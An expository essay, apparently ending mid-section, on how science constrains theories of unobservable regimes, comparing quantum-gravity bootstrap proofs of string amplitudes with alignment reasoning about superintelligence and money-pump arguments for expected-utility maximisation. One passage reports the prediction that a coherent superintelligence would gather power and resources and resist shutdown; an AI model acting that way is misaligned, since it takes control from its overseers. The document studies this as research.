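# How science constrains theories of what it cannot observe, from quantum gravity to superintelligence

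## What makes a regime unobservable, and what can still be known about it

A regime is a range of conditions within which a system behaves in a characteristic way, as water does below its freezing point. Some theories concern inaccessible regimes, which researchers can currently neither observe nor experiment on. In physics, these include the inside of a black hole and the first instants of the universe. Artificial intelligence (AI) research has one too, because part of the field studies machines far more capable than any that exist. Researchers in both fields cannot test such theories directly, so they work out what any consistent theory must look like, run thought experiments, study extreme or simplified cases, and experiment on accessible systems that resemble the inaccessible one.

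The physical case with the longest record is quantum gravity, the search for a theory that combines quantum theory with general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. Quantum-gravitational effects should become strong at the Planck energy, about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ GeV (giga-electronvolts, a unit of energy in particle physics). The most powerful accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider, collides protons at about 1.4 × 10⁴ GeV, roughly 10¹⁵ times lower. The corresponding distance, the Planck length, is about 10⁻³⁵ metres. *Spacetime and the Philosophical Challenge of Quantum Gravity* (Butterfield and Isham, 1999) compares it with the diameter of a quark, one of the constituents of the proton, which is at most about 10⁻¹⁸ metres. In powers of ten, the Planck length is about as much smaller than a quark as a quark is smaller than a metre.

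In AI, the inaccessible object is superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in practically all cognitive work, and none exists. Alignment is the task of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend, though some writers require more. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also gives a humanist definition, under which aligned systems serve and benefit humanity, and notes that alignment concerns what systems must not do as well as what they can do. Alignment is therefore awkward to test even on existing systems, because a good score on a sample of tasks is evidence of an ability but much weaker evidence that a system will never do some particular thing.

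### Why quantum theory and general relativity conflict

In quantum theory, a system need not have a definite position or energy before someone measures it. It can be in a superposition, a combination of several states, and the theory gives only the probability of each possible result. Under Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, certain pairs of quantities, such as position and momentum, cannot both have sharp values at once. Quantum field theory extends quantum theory to fields, such as the electromagnetic field, and covers every known force except gravity.

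In general relativity, gravity is the curvature of spacetime, the four-dimensional combination of space and time. Matter and energy curve spacetime, and the curvature determines how matter moves. Spacetime is therefore a physical thing that changes, and detectors have recorded waves in it.

Rovelli (2008) explains in *Unfinished revolution* that general relativity and quantum theory each rest on an assumption that the other contradicts. General relativity treats the gravitational field as classical, with a definite value everywhere and a determined future, but in quantum theory every field that changes has quantum properties. Conventional quantum field theory needs a fixed background spacetime, which general relativity does not have. Hedrich (2011), in *Raumzeitkonzeptionen in der Quantengravitation*, adds that the theories also conflict over time, which is a single external parameter in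 quantum mechanics but a local, changeable part of spacetime in general relativity.

Most of physics doesn't require combining quantum theory with general relativity. Gravity has almost no effect on an electron in an atom, and quantum effects are negligible in a planet's orbit. Physicists think they need both theories under extreme conditions. *Why Do We Want a Theory of Quantum Gravity?* (Crowther, 2025) lists the cores of black holes and the big bang, where densities may reach 10⁹³ grams per cubic centimetre.

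A short calculation shows where the trouble starts, and it needs no theory of quantum gravity. Suppose someone wants to locate an object of mass *m* to within a distance *x*. By the uncertainty principle, *x* must exceed roughly ħ/(*mv*), where ħ is Planck's constant and *v* is the uncertainty in the object's velocity. Since *v* cannot exceed the speed of light *c*, it follows that *x* > ħ/(*mc*). A heavier object thus permits a sharper position. But general relativity limits how much mass fits into a small region. Once *x* falls below about *Gm*/*c*², where *G* is Newton's constant, the region collapses into a black hole and the object disappears from view. Multiply the two inequalities and the mass drops out:

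*x*² > ħ*G*/*c*³, so *x* > √(ħ*G*/*c*³) ≈ 10⁻³⁵ metres.

According to Rovelli, gravity, relativity and quantum theory together appear to prevent anyone from determining a position more precisely than the Planck length. The argument is rough, and it assumes that relativity and quantum theory both hold right up to the scale where physicists expect them to fail. It is typical of the field in that it derives a claim about an unobservable regime by requiring two well-tested theories to hold at the same time.

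### Out of reach for different reasons

Evans and Thébault (2019), in *On the Limits of Experimental Knowledge*, sort phenomena that the senses cannot detect by the kind of causal contact people have with them. Experimenters can both measure and reorient the spin of an electron. They cannot act on a pair of merging black holes, but the gravitational waves from the merger reach Earth. According to current physics, nothing reaches us from behind a black hole's horizon, so what lies there is inaccessible in principle. Other phenomena are inaccessible only in practice, and Evans and Thébault note that which ones these are changes with technology.

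Whether a regime could be observed later depends on why it cannot be observed now. The Planck scale is beyond the reach of any foreseeable accelerator, and Butterfield and Isham even suggest treating it as inaccessible in principle. But they also find a gap in the usual argument that quantum-gravity effects are undetectable. The argument assumes that these effects shrink in proportion to some power of *E*/*E*ₚ, the energy of the experiment divided by the Planck energy. At the Large Hadron Collider this ratio is about 10⁻¹⁵, which would make the effects far too small to detect. But an effect might depend on the ratio in another way, for instance through its logarithm, and the natural logarithm of 10⁻¹⁵ is only about −35. Nobody knows which kind of effect to expect without having the theory, so judging the effects unobservable already requires assumptions about the theory.

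Physicists can already test some approaches to quantum gravity indirectly, because these approaches suggest slight violations of Lorentz invariance, the rule that the laws of physics are the same for all observers in uniform motion. Crowther reports that searches have found no violation and have set tight limits on any that might exist. Experimenters also hope to test in the laboratory whether gravity can link two small masses in a distinctively quantum way.

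Time is the obstacle to observing the early universe. Nobody can rerun the big bang, but better telescopes may detect traces of it that earlier ones missed. Observations can improve only while such traces survive.

Danger is a different sort of barrier, because someone could run the trial, but a failure might be irreversible. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) groups alignment with climate engineering and the containment of synthetic organisms as fields that face radical uncertainty. In these fields, people want a reason to expect safety that does not depend on running the trial.

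Finally, the object may not exist yet. A superintelligence will be observable once somebody builds one, which could happen within years, but if the system is dangerous, the observations will arrive together with the danger. Unlike physics at the Planck scale, which already exists and does not depend on what physicists do, a future AI system will have properties that depend partly on how its developers build it, so a theory of superintelligence may have to cover many different possible machines.

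### Listing the candidates and striking them out

How researchers learn about a place they cannot see is clearest in a case where they succeeded. The light that nuclear reactions produce in the core of a star travels about a centimetre before it interacts with the surrounding plasma, and the starlight that reaches Earth comes from the surface layers. Even so, Evans and Thébault count the theory of those reactions as established. Any candidate reaction has to produce the mixture of isotopes that astronomers find in space, and it has to run at a speed that fits the temperatures and lifetimes of stars. The physicist George Gamow's proposals of the 1930s failed on these grounds. Some implied the wrong amounts of lithium, beryllium or helium, and others contained reactions that were too fast or too slow. Two processes that turn hydrogen into helium survived, and laboratory measurements of reaction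 rates indicate which of them dominates in a star of a given size. (Neutrinos, particles that barely interact with matter, do escape from the core, and detectors on Earth have since recorded them.)

Most work on inaccessible regimes uses the same procedure, with less evidence. Researchers set out the possible theories and remove those that violate a constraint. In Crowther's usage, a constraint is a condition whose violation normally counts as a reason to reject a theory, while a desideratum is a feature that would be welcome but that a correct theory might lack. Unification of all the forces is a desideratum on this view, although some physicists treat it as much more. A researcher who mistakes a desideratum for a constraint may reject the true theory.

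The main constraint on a theory of quantum gravity is that it must agree with general relativity and ordinary quantum theory wherever experiments have confirmed them. Isham (1995), in *Structural Issues in Quantum Gravity*, called this the minimal requirement and saw no broad consensus on anything beyond it. Meeting it still means agreeing with a century of measurements, from atomic spectra to the orbits of planets.

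A reply Carlo Rovelli gave in 2007, quoted by Hedrich, suggests that this constraint is strong in practice. Critics thought the search futile because anything might happen at such remote scales. Rovelli answered that if that were the problem, physicists would have plenty of complete and predictive theories to choose from, but "we haven't any". It was proving very hard to find a theory that was internally consistent and also consistent with both old theories.

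The reply is a good answer to the charge that anything goes, but it does not quite show that few consistent theories exist. Physicists may have failed to complete one because the mathematics is hard. Butterfield and Isham see the field less favourably, as a wide range of unfinished schemes that reflect their makers' philosophical leanings. They also describe a limit on how far inherited knowledge can narrow the candidates. Apart from technical exceptions, all theories that respect Lorentz invariance and in which a certain standard type of particle, the graviton, carries gravity make the same predictions for low-energy collisions. Candidates that pass the inherited test might therefore differ only at energies nobody can reach.

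Rovelli (1999), in *Quantum spacetime*, argues from history that we should trust the central insights of old theories well beyond the conditions in which anyone has tested them. Around 1900, Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism seemed incompatible with Galileo's principle that velocity is only relative. Einstein arrived at special relativity by keeping both and giving up the assumption, which everyone had made without noticing, that if two distant events are simultaneous for one observer, they are simultaneous for all. Paul Dirac similarly combined special relativity with quantum theory, which led him to predict antimatter.

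These precedents are impressive, but physicists could soon check them by observation. They found the positron, the electron's antiparticle, in 1932, within a few years of Dirac's work. Newton's mechanics had at least as good a record in its day, yet it fails at high speeds. Rovelli grants that picking out the true insight in an old theory is never automatic, and today's approaches to quantum gravity disagree about which insights to keep. String theory in its usual formulation starts from a fixed background spacetime, while Rovelli regards the absence of such a background as the chief lesson of general relativity.

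### Systems that do not exist yet

Alignment researchers call their version of this difficulty the problem of epistemic access. They cannot yet study the systems they most need to understand. Some of them compare this to the position of a doctor who has to cure a disease that has not appeared yet, with no patients to examine and no way to find out whether a drug works.

Scientists test the predictions of their models, and engineers build something, watch it fail, repair it and try again. Neither can do this with a superintelligence before one exists, and a serious enough first failure might leave no second attempt. Scientific methods may still be useful, but a result from an experiment or a model needs a further argument that it will hold for a system that does not exist yet. In ordinary engineering, a trial of the system itself shows whether the result holds.

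Researchers have responded with three broad strategies. Some experiment on current AI systems, study how they go wrong, and hope that the lessons apply to stronger ones. Others use formal theories of rational belief and choice to work out how a perfect reasoner would behave. This approach depends less on the details of present technology, but its connection to real systems is looser. A smaller group studies intelligence in nature. Evolution, for example, selected humans for leaving descendants, yet humans pursue many other goals, and an AI system might likewise develop aims that differ from those its training rewarded.

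Physics has close counterparts to the first two in experiments on accessible substitutes and the study of limiting cases. But any candidate theory of quantum gravity must also agree with two existing theories of enormous precision. Alignment has no comparably established theory of what goals a trained system will acquire. The laws of physics and the limits of computation constrain any machine, but they leave its goals almost entirely open, so alignment researchers have far fewer grounds for ruling out candidate theories. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes a code of conduct for the field that includes reproducibility, organised scepticism and claims in proportion to the evidence. Such a code would help researchers catch mistakes, but it cannot replace the missing theory.

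Alignment researchers have an advantage over physicists studying quantum gravity, because more of what they study is becoming observable. The Large Hadron Collider reaches about seven times the energy of its predecessor, the Tevatron, but is still fifteen powers of ten short of the Planck energy. In AI, researchers can now run experiments under conditions that were hypothetical a few years ago. By December 2026, AI systems had surpassed human experts in parts of mathematics and settled famous open conjectures, though they remained unreliable at much other work, especially open-ended tasks. Researchers can therefore watch what happens when a system surpasses the people who supervise it, in at least one field. However, mathematics is easier to supervise than most fields because a computer can check a finished formal proof line by line, even if the result is beyond human ability. Most of the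 work that people would want from a superintelligence can't be checked this way.

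## Deriving a theory of gravity from consistency alone

Rovelli's reply to the critics, that physicists have no surplus of consistent theories of quantum gravity, suggests a strategy. If consistency is so hard to achieve, it might be enough, or nearly enough, to single out the right theory. Physicists call a derivation of this kind a bootstrap. They write down conditions that any acceptable theory must meet, add further assumptions where they need them, and work out which theories remain. (Decision theorists do something similar when they ask what consistent preferences imply about an agent's behaviour.)

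Since 2024, several groups have used bootstrap methods to prove that, under certain assumptions, the scattering formulas of string theory are the only ones possible. Nobody can observe the regime these theorems describe, so their bearing on actual gravity depends on the assumptions, some of which have much better support than others.

### What the bootstrap constrains

A bootstrap usually constrains the scattering amplitude. When two particles collide and two come out, the amplitude is a complex number that depends on the energy and angle of the collision. The square of its magnitude gives the probability that the particles emerge that way. Theorists can study amplitudes at the Planck energy even though nobody can produce such a collision.

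Two numbers describe such a collision. The variable *s* is the square of the total energy, and *t* measures the momentum that passes from one particle to the other, and therefore how hard they deflect each other. A third variable, *u*, is like *t* with the outgoing particles swapped, but for massless particles *s* + *t* + *u* = 0, so *s* and *t* determine *u*. In a real collision *s* is positive and *t* is zero or negative, but physicists treat both as complex variables and study the amplitude *A*(*s*, *t*) at values that no collision has.

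The most informative features of an amplitude are its poles, the values of *s* at which it becomes infinite. A pole at *s* = *m*² means that the colliding particles can briefly merge into a single particle of mass *m*. Near the pole the amplitude looks like *R*(*t*)/(*m*² − *s*), where the numerator *R*(*t*) is called the residue. An intermediate particle with spin (intrinsic angular momentum) *J* contributes a polynomial in *t* of degree *J* to the residue. The poles and residues therefore show which particles a theory contains, along with their masses, spins and strengths of interaction.

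Physicists then impose requirements on this function.

- Lorentz invariance means that the amplitude can depend only on quantities such as *s* and *t*, on which all observers in uniform motion agree.
- Unitarity means that the probabilities of all possible outcomes add up to one. It also implies that each spin contributes to a residue with a positive sign or not at all, because its contribution is proportional to the square of an interaction strength.
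- Locality means that objects influence each other only where they meet, or by sending something through the space between them. In practice, physicists require each residue to be a polynomial, so that only finitely many spins share a given mass.
- Crossing symmetry means that one function describes several processes, which differ by exchanging an incoming particle for an outgoing antiparticle. In the simplest case this gives *A*(*s*, *t*) = *A*(*t*, *s*), so energy and momentum transfer can trade places.

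The proofs also assume that the amplitude is a smooth function of its complex variables except at its poles. Physicists originally justified this assumption by causality, the principle that no signal travels faster than light.

Suppose that the amplitude falls to zero at high energy. Complex analysis then allows physicists to write it as a sum over its poles in *s* alone, with a polynomial in *t* for each. By crossing symmetry, the same sum must also have poles in *t*. A finite sum of polynomials is never infinite at a finite value of *t*, so the sum must have infinitely many terms. A theory of this kind therefore needs infinitely many particles, with ever higher masses and spins.

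### What string theory is, and what its amplitudes look like

String theory has such a tower. Its basic objects are tiny vibrating strings instead of points, and from a distance each pattern of vibration looks like a different particle. An open string, which has two free ends, can vibrate as a massless particle of spin one, like the photon. A closed string, which forms a loop, can vibrate as a massless particle of spin two, which is what a graviton has to be. String theory therefore contains gravity without anyone adding it. It also predicts specific new particles of high spin at or below the Planck energy.

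For the scattering of open strings, string theory gives the Veneziano amplitude. In units where the squared masses are one apart, it is

*A*(*s*, *t*) = Γ(−*s*) Γ(−*t*) / Γ(−*s* − *t*).

The gamma function, Γ, extends the factorial beyond whole numbers, and it becomes infinite at 0, −1, −2 and so on. The amplitude therefore has poles at *s* = 0, 1, 2 and so on. Exchanging *s* and *t* leaves it unchanged.

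The residues have a pattern that the proofs exploit, and level 2, the pole at *s* = 2, shows it well. Near this pole Γ(−*s*) behaves like ½ × 1/(2 − *s*). The remaining factor is Γ(−*t*)/Γ(−*t* − 2), which the rule Γ(*x* + 1) = *x*Γ(*x*), applied twice, turns into (−*t* − 1)(−*t* − 2). The residue is therefore

*R*(2, *t*) = (*t* + 1)(*t* + 2)/2.

The residue at level 2 is a polynomial of degree two in *t*, so the highest spin at this level is two. It is zero at *t* = −1 and *t* = −2. The residue at level 1 is *t* + 1, and at level 3 it is (*t* + 1)(*t* + 2)(*t* + 3)/6. Each level keeps the zeros of the level below and adds one. At *t* = −1, the residues at level 1 and above are all zero, and the amplitude reduces to −1/*s*. At *t* = −2, only the poles at *s* = 0 and *s* = 1 remain, and the amplitude is 1/(*s*(*s* − 1)).

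For closed strings, and so for gravitons, the corresponding formula is the Virasoro-Shapiro amplitude, which is the same for any ordering of the three variables:

Γ(−*s*) Γ(−*t*) Γ(−*u*) / [Γ(1 + *s*) Γ(1 + *t*) Γ(1 + *u*)].

### From zeros to strings

Cheung, Remmen and colleagues (2025), in *Strings from Almost Nothing*, showed that zeros of this kind are not unique to strings. Their argument concerns very high energy at a fixed momentum transfer, where the amplitude behaves like a power of the energy, (−*s*)^α(*t*). The exponent α depends on *t*, and for the Veneziano amplitude it equals *t*.

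This power has to match the endless row of poles along the positive *s* axis. If α is not a whole number, the power has a branch cut there: its value just above the axis differs from its value just below. A long row of poles looks like this jump from far away. But if α is a whole number, say −2, the power is 1/*s*², which has no jump. So wherever α(*t*) passes through a negative whole number, the residues, or strengths, of the distant, high-level poles must be zero. The formula for the residue contains the factor sin πα(*t*), which is zero at those points.

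This much follows from the general requirements. At lower levels the zeros may lie somewhat away from their predicted positions. Cheung and colleagues calculated the residues of three non-string amplitudes up to level 80 and found that the zeros moved towards the predicted positions as the level rose. They needed two more assumptions to arrive at string theory.

One assumption, ultrasoftness, is that for any power of the energy, the amplitude falls off faster than that power at some momentum transfer. The exponent α(*t*) then goes to minus infinity as *t* does, passing every negative whole number, so the residues need infinitely many zeros. The other assumption, minimal zeros, is that the residues have only the required zeros, and that these lie exactly at the predicted positions at every level.

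With minimal zeros, each residue is a product of factors of the form α(*t*) + *r*, where *r* is a whole number, and each level keeps all the zeros of the level below. The shared zeros cancel in the ratio of two neighbouring residues, which leaves a polynomial in *t*. Then α must either grow like a logarithm or be a polynomial itself. Ultrasoftness rules out the logarithm, because the amplitude would then grow at large negative *t* instead of fading. Comparing two expressions for how fast the residues grow from level to level shows that α must be a straight line and that the squared masses must be evenly spaced. The calculation therefore derives the string spectrum without assuming it.

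Cheung, Hillman and Remmen (2024) had already solved the remaining problem in *A Bootstrap Principle for the Spectrum and Scattering of Strings*. They imposed crossing symmetry at the special values of *t* where the infinite sum stops after a few terms. They found a family of solutions with three adjustable parameters, although one would expect none, because up to level *n* there are roughly *n*² equations for about 3*n* unknowns. Unitarity restricts one parameter to its string value, and ultrasoftness sets the other two to zero, which leaves only the Veneziano amplitude. The gravitational case is much the same, except that each zero is double, and it leads to the Virasoro-Shapiro amplitude.

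The derivation therefore depends heavily on the added assumptions. If the amplitude only has to vanish at high energy, a continuous range of alternatives to the Veneziano amplitude survives. For closed strings, *Uniqueness Criteria for the Virasoro-Shapiro Amplitude* (Cheung, Hillman and Remmen, 2024) found similar alternatives, but most of those that describe gravitons behave no better at high energy than general relativity does. In general relativity, the tree-level amplitude grows with energy until the calculated probabilities exceed one. An acceptable theory of gravity must control this growth somehow, but unitarity does not require it to be ultrasoft.

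The minimal zeros assumption is harder to justify. Cheung and colleagues call it their least conservative condition and accept that extra zeros would not make an amplitude inconsistent. Their proof still works with some extra zeros, as long as the required zeros greatly outnumber them. The assumption defines the simplest consistent amplitude, but the amplitude that describes nature need not be the simplest.

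### A rival with infinitely many spins

Other physicists have replaced the assumption about zeros with one about symmetry. Supersymmetry pairs each particle with partners whose spin differs by one half, and maximal supersymmetry has as many of these pairings as a theory of a given kind allows. Maximal supersymmetry relates the amplitudes of many particles, so one function describes all the collisions in which two particles enter and two leave.

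Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Infrared Consistency and the Uniqueness of String Amplitudes*, used collisions involving six particles in total. Such a collision can happen as two four-particle collisions with one particle travelling between them, so consistency for six particles also restricts the four-particle amplitude. They also imposed scalar parity, the condition that certain amplitudes for spinless particles are unchanged by mirror reflection. From these conditions they derived an equation relating products of the four-particle amplitude at different values of *s* and *t*. They then applied positivity, the part of unitarity that forbids negative contributions, and assumptions about behaviour at high energy.

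For a gauge theory, the type of theory that describes the electromagnetic and nuclear forces, these conditions select the Veneziano amplitude. They rule out, for example, a simple alternative in which all the new particles have the same mass and contribute with a total strength *c*. Expanding this amplitude in powers of the energy gives a series of conditions on *c*. One pair of terms requires *c* = 5/2, but another requires *c*² = 35/8, or *c* of about 2.09, and no value satisfies both. In this case Huang and colleagues did not have to assume that each mass has finitely many spins, because they could derive it.

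Gravity turned out differently. Its equation leaves the masses free, and a competitor with a single mass *m* passes every test:

κ²/(*stu*) + 2κ²/[(*m*² − *s*)(*m*² − *t*)(*m*² − *u*)],

where κ² is proportional to Newton's constant. The term on the left is ordinary gravity and the other contains all the new particles. Its residue at *s* = *m*² is proportional to 1/[(*m*² − *t*)(2*m*² + *t*)], which is not a polynomial. This amplitude therefore has particles of spin 0, 2, 4 and so on without end, all with the same mass, and every one of them contributes with the positive sign that unitarity demands.

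Huang and colleagues could exclude it only by assuming that the lightest massive level has finitely many spins. The residue must then be a polynomial, so something has to cancel its pole at *t* = *m*², and only another particle with squared mass 2*m*² can do this. That particle adds a pole at *t* = 2*m*², which requires another particle with squared mass 3*m*², and so on, producing the evenly spaced squared masses of the closed string.

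A few months earlier, Berman, Caron-Huot and colleagues (2026), in *Gravitational Effective Theories with Maximal Supersymmetry and a Peculiar Parity*, had mapped the permitted amplitudes on a computer. They worked with effective theories, which are accurate within a limited regime and summarise unknown finer detail in a few measurable numbers. The region of permitted values for these numbers had two sharp corners, with the string at one and the infinite-spin rival at the other. When they assumed a larger internal symmetry among the particles, the parity condition and positivity ruled out strings and every other correction to supergravity, the supersymmetric version of general relativity, so which theory is "unique" depends on the symmetry assumed.

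Physicists have good reason to reject the infinite-spin rival, because a state with finite energy and unlimited spin would extend through all of space, which violates locality. The rival may also fail for larger numbers of particles, since nobody has shown that it extends to a consistent set of amplitudes for them. Still, positivity and supersymmetry do not single out one theory of gravity, although they do so for gauge theory.

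### Which premises come from experiment

Lorentz invariance and unitarity have the best support. Searches for violations of Lorentz invariance have found none, and no quantum experiment has required probabilities that don't add up to one. Applying either principle at the Planck energy is an extrapolation of the kind Rovelli defends on historical grounds. Crossing symmetry and smoothness also have decent support, since physicists used both successfully in the 1950s and 1960s to analyse collisions of strongly interacting particles.

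The technical conditions are less secure. Many of the proofs assume a limit on how fast an amplitude can grow with energy. Wan, Wang and Zhou (2026) point out in *IR extremality and UV softness in string bootstrap* that physicists have rigorously proved such a limit only for massive particles and commonly assume it for massless ones. Gravitons are massless, and exchanging one also makes the amplitude infinite at *t* = 0, where many of the arguments would otherwise evaluate it.

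No experiment supports maximal supersymmetry. If it held exactly in our world, each known particle would have partners of the same mass, and detectors would have found them long ago. Theorists assume it because it makes the calculations manageable. Berman and colleagues call the parity condition peculiar because it cannot be defined for all the particles in the theory, and quantum corrections inevitably break it. No one knows whether a deeper principle explains the condition.

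Another worry is that one of the assumptions came from string theory itself. Cheung, Hillman and Remmen openly looked for hints in the known string amplitudes and took one odd property of those amplitudes as an input. A derivation from premises chosen this way is weaker evidence for string theory than one from premises that physicists would have accepted without knowing the answer. It is still useful because a sceptic can see exactly which statements to deny. This makes it more definite than the familiar argument that string theory deserves confidence because nobody has found an alternative.

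Numerical evidence of uniqueness can also mislead. Physicists had hoped that the Veneziano amplitude has the smallest possible value of a certain low-energy number once a few others are fixed. Wan and colleagues found by computer that its value came within about 10⁻⁴ of the minimum, and the gap shrank as they added constraints. But they then constructed two explicit amplitudes with lower values. The Veneziano amplitude gave the true minimum only when they also required amplitudes to fall off very rapidly at high energy.

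All these results hold at tree level, which is the leading term when physicists calculate an amplitude as a series in the strength of the interaction. This term comes from diagrams without closed loops and is a good approximation when the interaction is weak. It omits the decay of intermediate particles, the formation of black holes, and the later terms in the series, which describe particles being created and reabsorbed along the way. Gravity grows stronger with energy, and near the Planck energy the later terms are as large as the leading one. The theorems therefore apply best if strings are much longer than the Planck length, so that their effects appear while gravity is still weak. If gravity has no such regime, the theorems do not apply.

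Going beyond tree level might strengthen the case for strings or weaken it. Loops add consistency conditions, which have been restrictive in the past. At tree level, the superstring's Veneziano amplitude satisfies positivity in any number of spacetime dimensions up to ten. For the original version of string theory, a loop calculation was one of the calculations that fixed the number of dimensions at 26.

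### The bootstrap of the strong force

The number 26 comes from an earlier bootstrap, which had nothing to do with gravity. In the 1950s and 1960s, physicists wanted a theory of the strong force, which holds atomic nuclei together. The usual methods of quantum field theory failed because they expand in powers of a force's strength, and the strong force is too strong for such a series to be useful. Many physicists therefore worked directly with the S-matrix, the collection of all scattering amplitudes. *From S-matrix theory to strings* (Van Leeuwen, 2024) describes how Geoffrey Chew at Berkeley conjectured that the consistency conditions have exactly one solution, which would fix the mass and interactions of every strongly interacting particle. Each of these particles would consist of the others, so none would be elementary.

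A calculation with pions and the rho meson illustrates the bootstrap. Two pions attract each other by exchanging a rho, and they can merge to form one. Physicists assumed a mass and an interaction strength for the exchanged rho, worked out the resulting force, and calculated the mass and strength of the rho that this force creates. The two sets of values had to agree, which gave two equations for two unknowns. In practice they ignored processes with more particles and used measured values as inputs. Chew conceded that nobody would ever have the complete solution, because it would have to include all the particles at once. David Gross, who was Chew's student, recalls in *Twenty Five Years of Asymptotic Freedom* that the physicist Francis Low considered the bootstrap less a theory than a tautology.

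In 1968 Gabriele Veneziano found his amplitude while looking for a formula that fitted the scattering of mesons. It had the right general pattern, with spin rising linearly with squared mass. When theorists tried to build a complete theory around it, consistency required a number that experiments put at about 0.5 to equal 1, which implied a massless particle that the short-range strong force does not have. Consistency also required spacetime to have 26 dimensions, a result that its discoverer, Claud Lovelace, called "obviously unworldly". The theorists kept their principles despite these conflicts with observation. Van Leeuwen argues that string theory lost touch with experiment at this point, because its builders wanted a theory without adjustable numbers. Theorists did not apply it to gravity, where experiments really are out of reach, until later.

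Meanwhile, experimenters at the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center (SLAC) were firing electrons at protons, and the results suggested that protons contain small, hard constituents. In 1973 Gross, Frank Wilczek and David Politzer discovered asymptotic freedom, the weakening of the force between quarks at short distances. According to *QCD at 50* (2024), this discovery led to a specific set of equations for the strong force, quantum chromodynamics (QCD), with sharp predictions. In November 1974, experimenters found new mesons whose energy levels resembled those of an electron bound to a positron, as expected from QCD for a heavy quark bound to its antiquark. According to *The Past and Future of S-Matrix Theory*, the properties of the S-matrix played only a very small part in the discovery of QCD, though John Schwarz, one of the founders of string theory, notes in *String Theory* that physicists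 still use S-matrix ideas where QCD calculations are too difficult.

The unwanted massless particles led physicists to revive string theory as a theory of gravity. In 1974 Schwarz and Joël Scherk proposed that one of these particles, which had spin two, was the graviton. Tamiaki Yoneya had noticed the same connection. The strings had to be about 10¹⁷ times shorter than in the theory of mesons. The mathematics stayed much the same, but it now described scales too small for any experiment to contradict it.

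QCD satisfies the requirements of the 1960s, including unitarity, Lorentz invariance and crossing symmetry. The mistake was to expect only one theory to satisfy them. Gross explains in *Asymptotic Freedom and the Emergence of QCD* that a theory of the same type can have a different symmetry group and any of many different sets of particles, and it will still be asymptotically free as long as there are not too many particles. Physicists needed experiments to find out which of these theories describes nature.

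The modern proofs avoid this mistake by adding premises strong enough to leave a single answer. But several of them rely on ultrasoftness, which the strong force turned out to lack. Quantum field theories such as QCD cannot be arbitrarily soft at high energy, and the SLAC results conflicted with the soft behaviour of string models. A physicist in 1968 who assumed ultrasoftness and minimal zeros for the strong force could have derived the Veneziano amplitude without a mathematical error and still been wrong about protons. Accelerator results exposed the false premise within a few years, but no comparable experiment with gravitons is in prospect.

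## Whether rationality requirements tell us how a superintelligence would behave

The proofs about string theory start from general requirements and arrive at a single theory. AI safety researchers make a similar argument about superintelligence. An agent with certain patterns of preference will accept a series of trades that leaves it worse off by its own standards. Supposedly, only agents that act as if they maximise expected utility are immune to such exploitation. A superintelligence would not be exploitable, so it would act this way, whoever built it and however it works inside.

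A utility function gives each outcome a number that represents how much the agent wants it. The expected utility of an action is the average of these numbers, weighted by the probability of each outcome. An action with a 30% chance of an outcome worth 10 and a 70% chance of one worth 0 has an expected utility of 3. An agent that maximises expected utility therefore prefers it to an action that is sure to produce an outcome worth 2.

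In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley traces the argument to a 2007 paper by Steve Omohundro. The argument's supporters usually go on to predict that such an agent would gather power and resources and resist shutdown. If they are right, we can learn a lot about a machine nobody has built from a few conditions on preferences.

### Paying for what you already have

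In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) imagines a new professor in 1955 choosing among three contracts. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000 a year, B is an associate professorship at $5,500, and C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. She prefers C to A because it pays much more. But she also prefers B to C and A to B, because in each case the first brings more prestige for slightly less money, so her preferences form a cycle.

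She starts with A. The dean offers her C for a $20 bribe, and she pays. He then offers B for another $20, then A for another $20, and she pays both times. She now has the contract she started with and is $60 poorer, and the dean can begin again. Philosophers call this a money pump.

The professor can escape this version if she knows all three offers in advance. Once she held B, she would pay to return to A, so accepting B means ending up with A at a total cost of $60. She would rather keep C, so she pays $20 for it and stops there, with a contract she prefers to the original.

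Gustafsson responds by changing the order of the offers. The dean first asks for $20 to let her keep A and end the meeting. If she refuses, he offers to swap A for B at no charge, and if she refuses again, A for C. The professor again reasons backwards. She would accept C at the last step, so one step earlier she is choosing between B and C, and she would take B. At the start she is therefore choosing between B and A less $20, and she prefers A even at that price. She pays $20 to keep a contract she already has, although she foresaw every offer. As long as small changes in her wealth do not alter her preferences, a longer version of the scheme costs her more than $1,000,000.

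### What the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem proves

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the best-known theorem about expected utility in 1944. It concerns preferences over lotteries, which are lists of possible outcomes with their probabilities. (A certain outcome counts as a lottery too.) An agent's preferences fit some expected-utility function if and only if they satisfy four axioms:

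- Completeness: for any lotteries X and Y, the agent likes X at least as much as Y, or Y at least as much as X. If both hold, it is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance of X to the same chance of Y when the alternative is Z in both cases.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and another is worse. Someone who would not accept even the tiniest risk of sudden death for a second candy bar violates this axiom.

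The theorem is not in dispute, but it is not about trades or exploitation. To conclude that an unexploitable agent maximises expected utility, one also needs a money pump against every violation of the axioms. Gustafsson builds pumps for completeness, transitivity and independence, but for continuity he finds only something close to one. An agent that violates continuity may pay a penny to remove a risk, however small the risk is. That may be strange, but the agent does get the risk removed in return.

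Thornley points out that the other theorems AI safety writers have relied on do not fill this gap. Some, like von Neumann and Morgenstern's, derive a utility function from axioms and are not about exploitation. Dutch book arguments concern guaranteed losses, but they constrain only an agent's beliefs. The complete class theorem comes closest. It concerns dominated strategies, which do worse than some alternative in at least one respect and better in none, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

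### Agents with gaps in their preferences

Critics attack completeness more than any other axiom. The game theorist Robert Aumann called it "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms, according to *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation* (2026). The case for the other axioms also depends on it, because Gustafsson's money-pump arguments for transitivity, continuity and the full version of independence assume that the agent already has complete preferences.

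Thornley illustrates incompleteness with a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Suppose you prefer neither. If you were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make you prefer it, just as adding a dollar to one of two identical piles of cash would make you prefer that pile. But you would probably still prefer neither, in which case you have a preferential gap and your preferences are incomplete.

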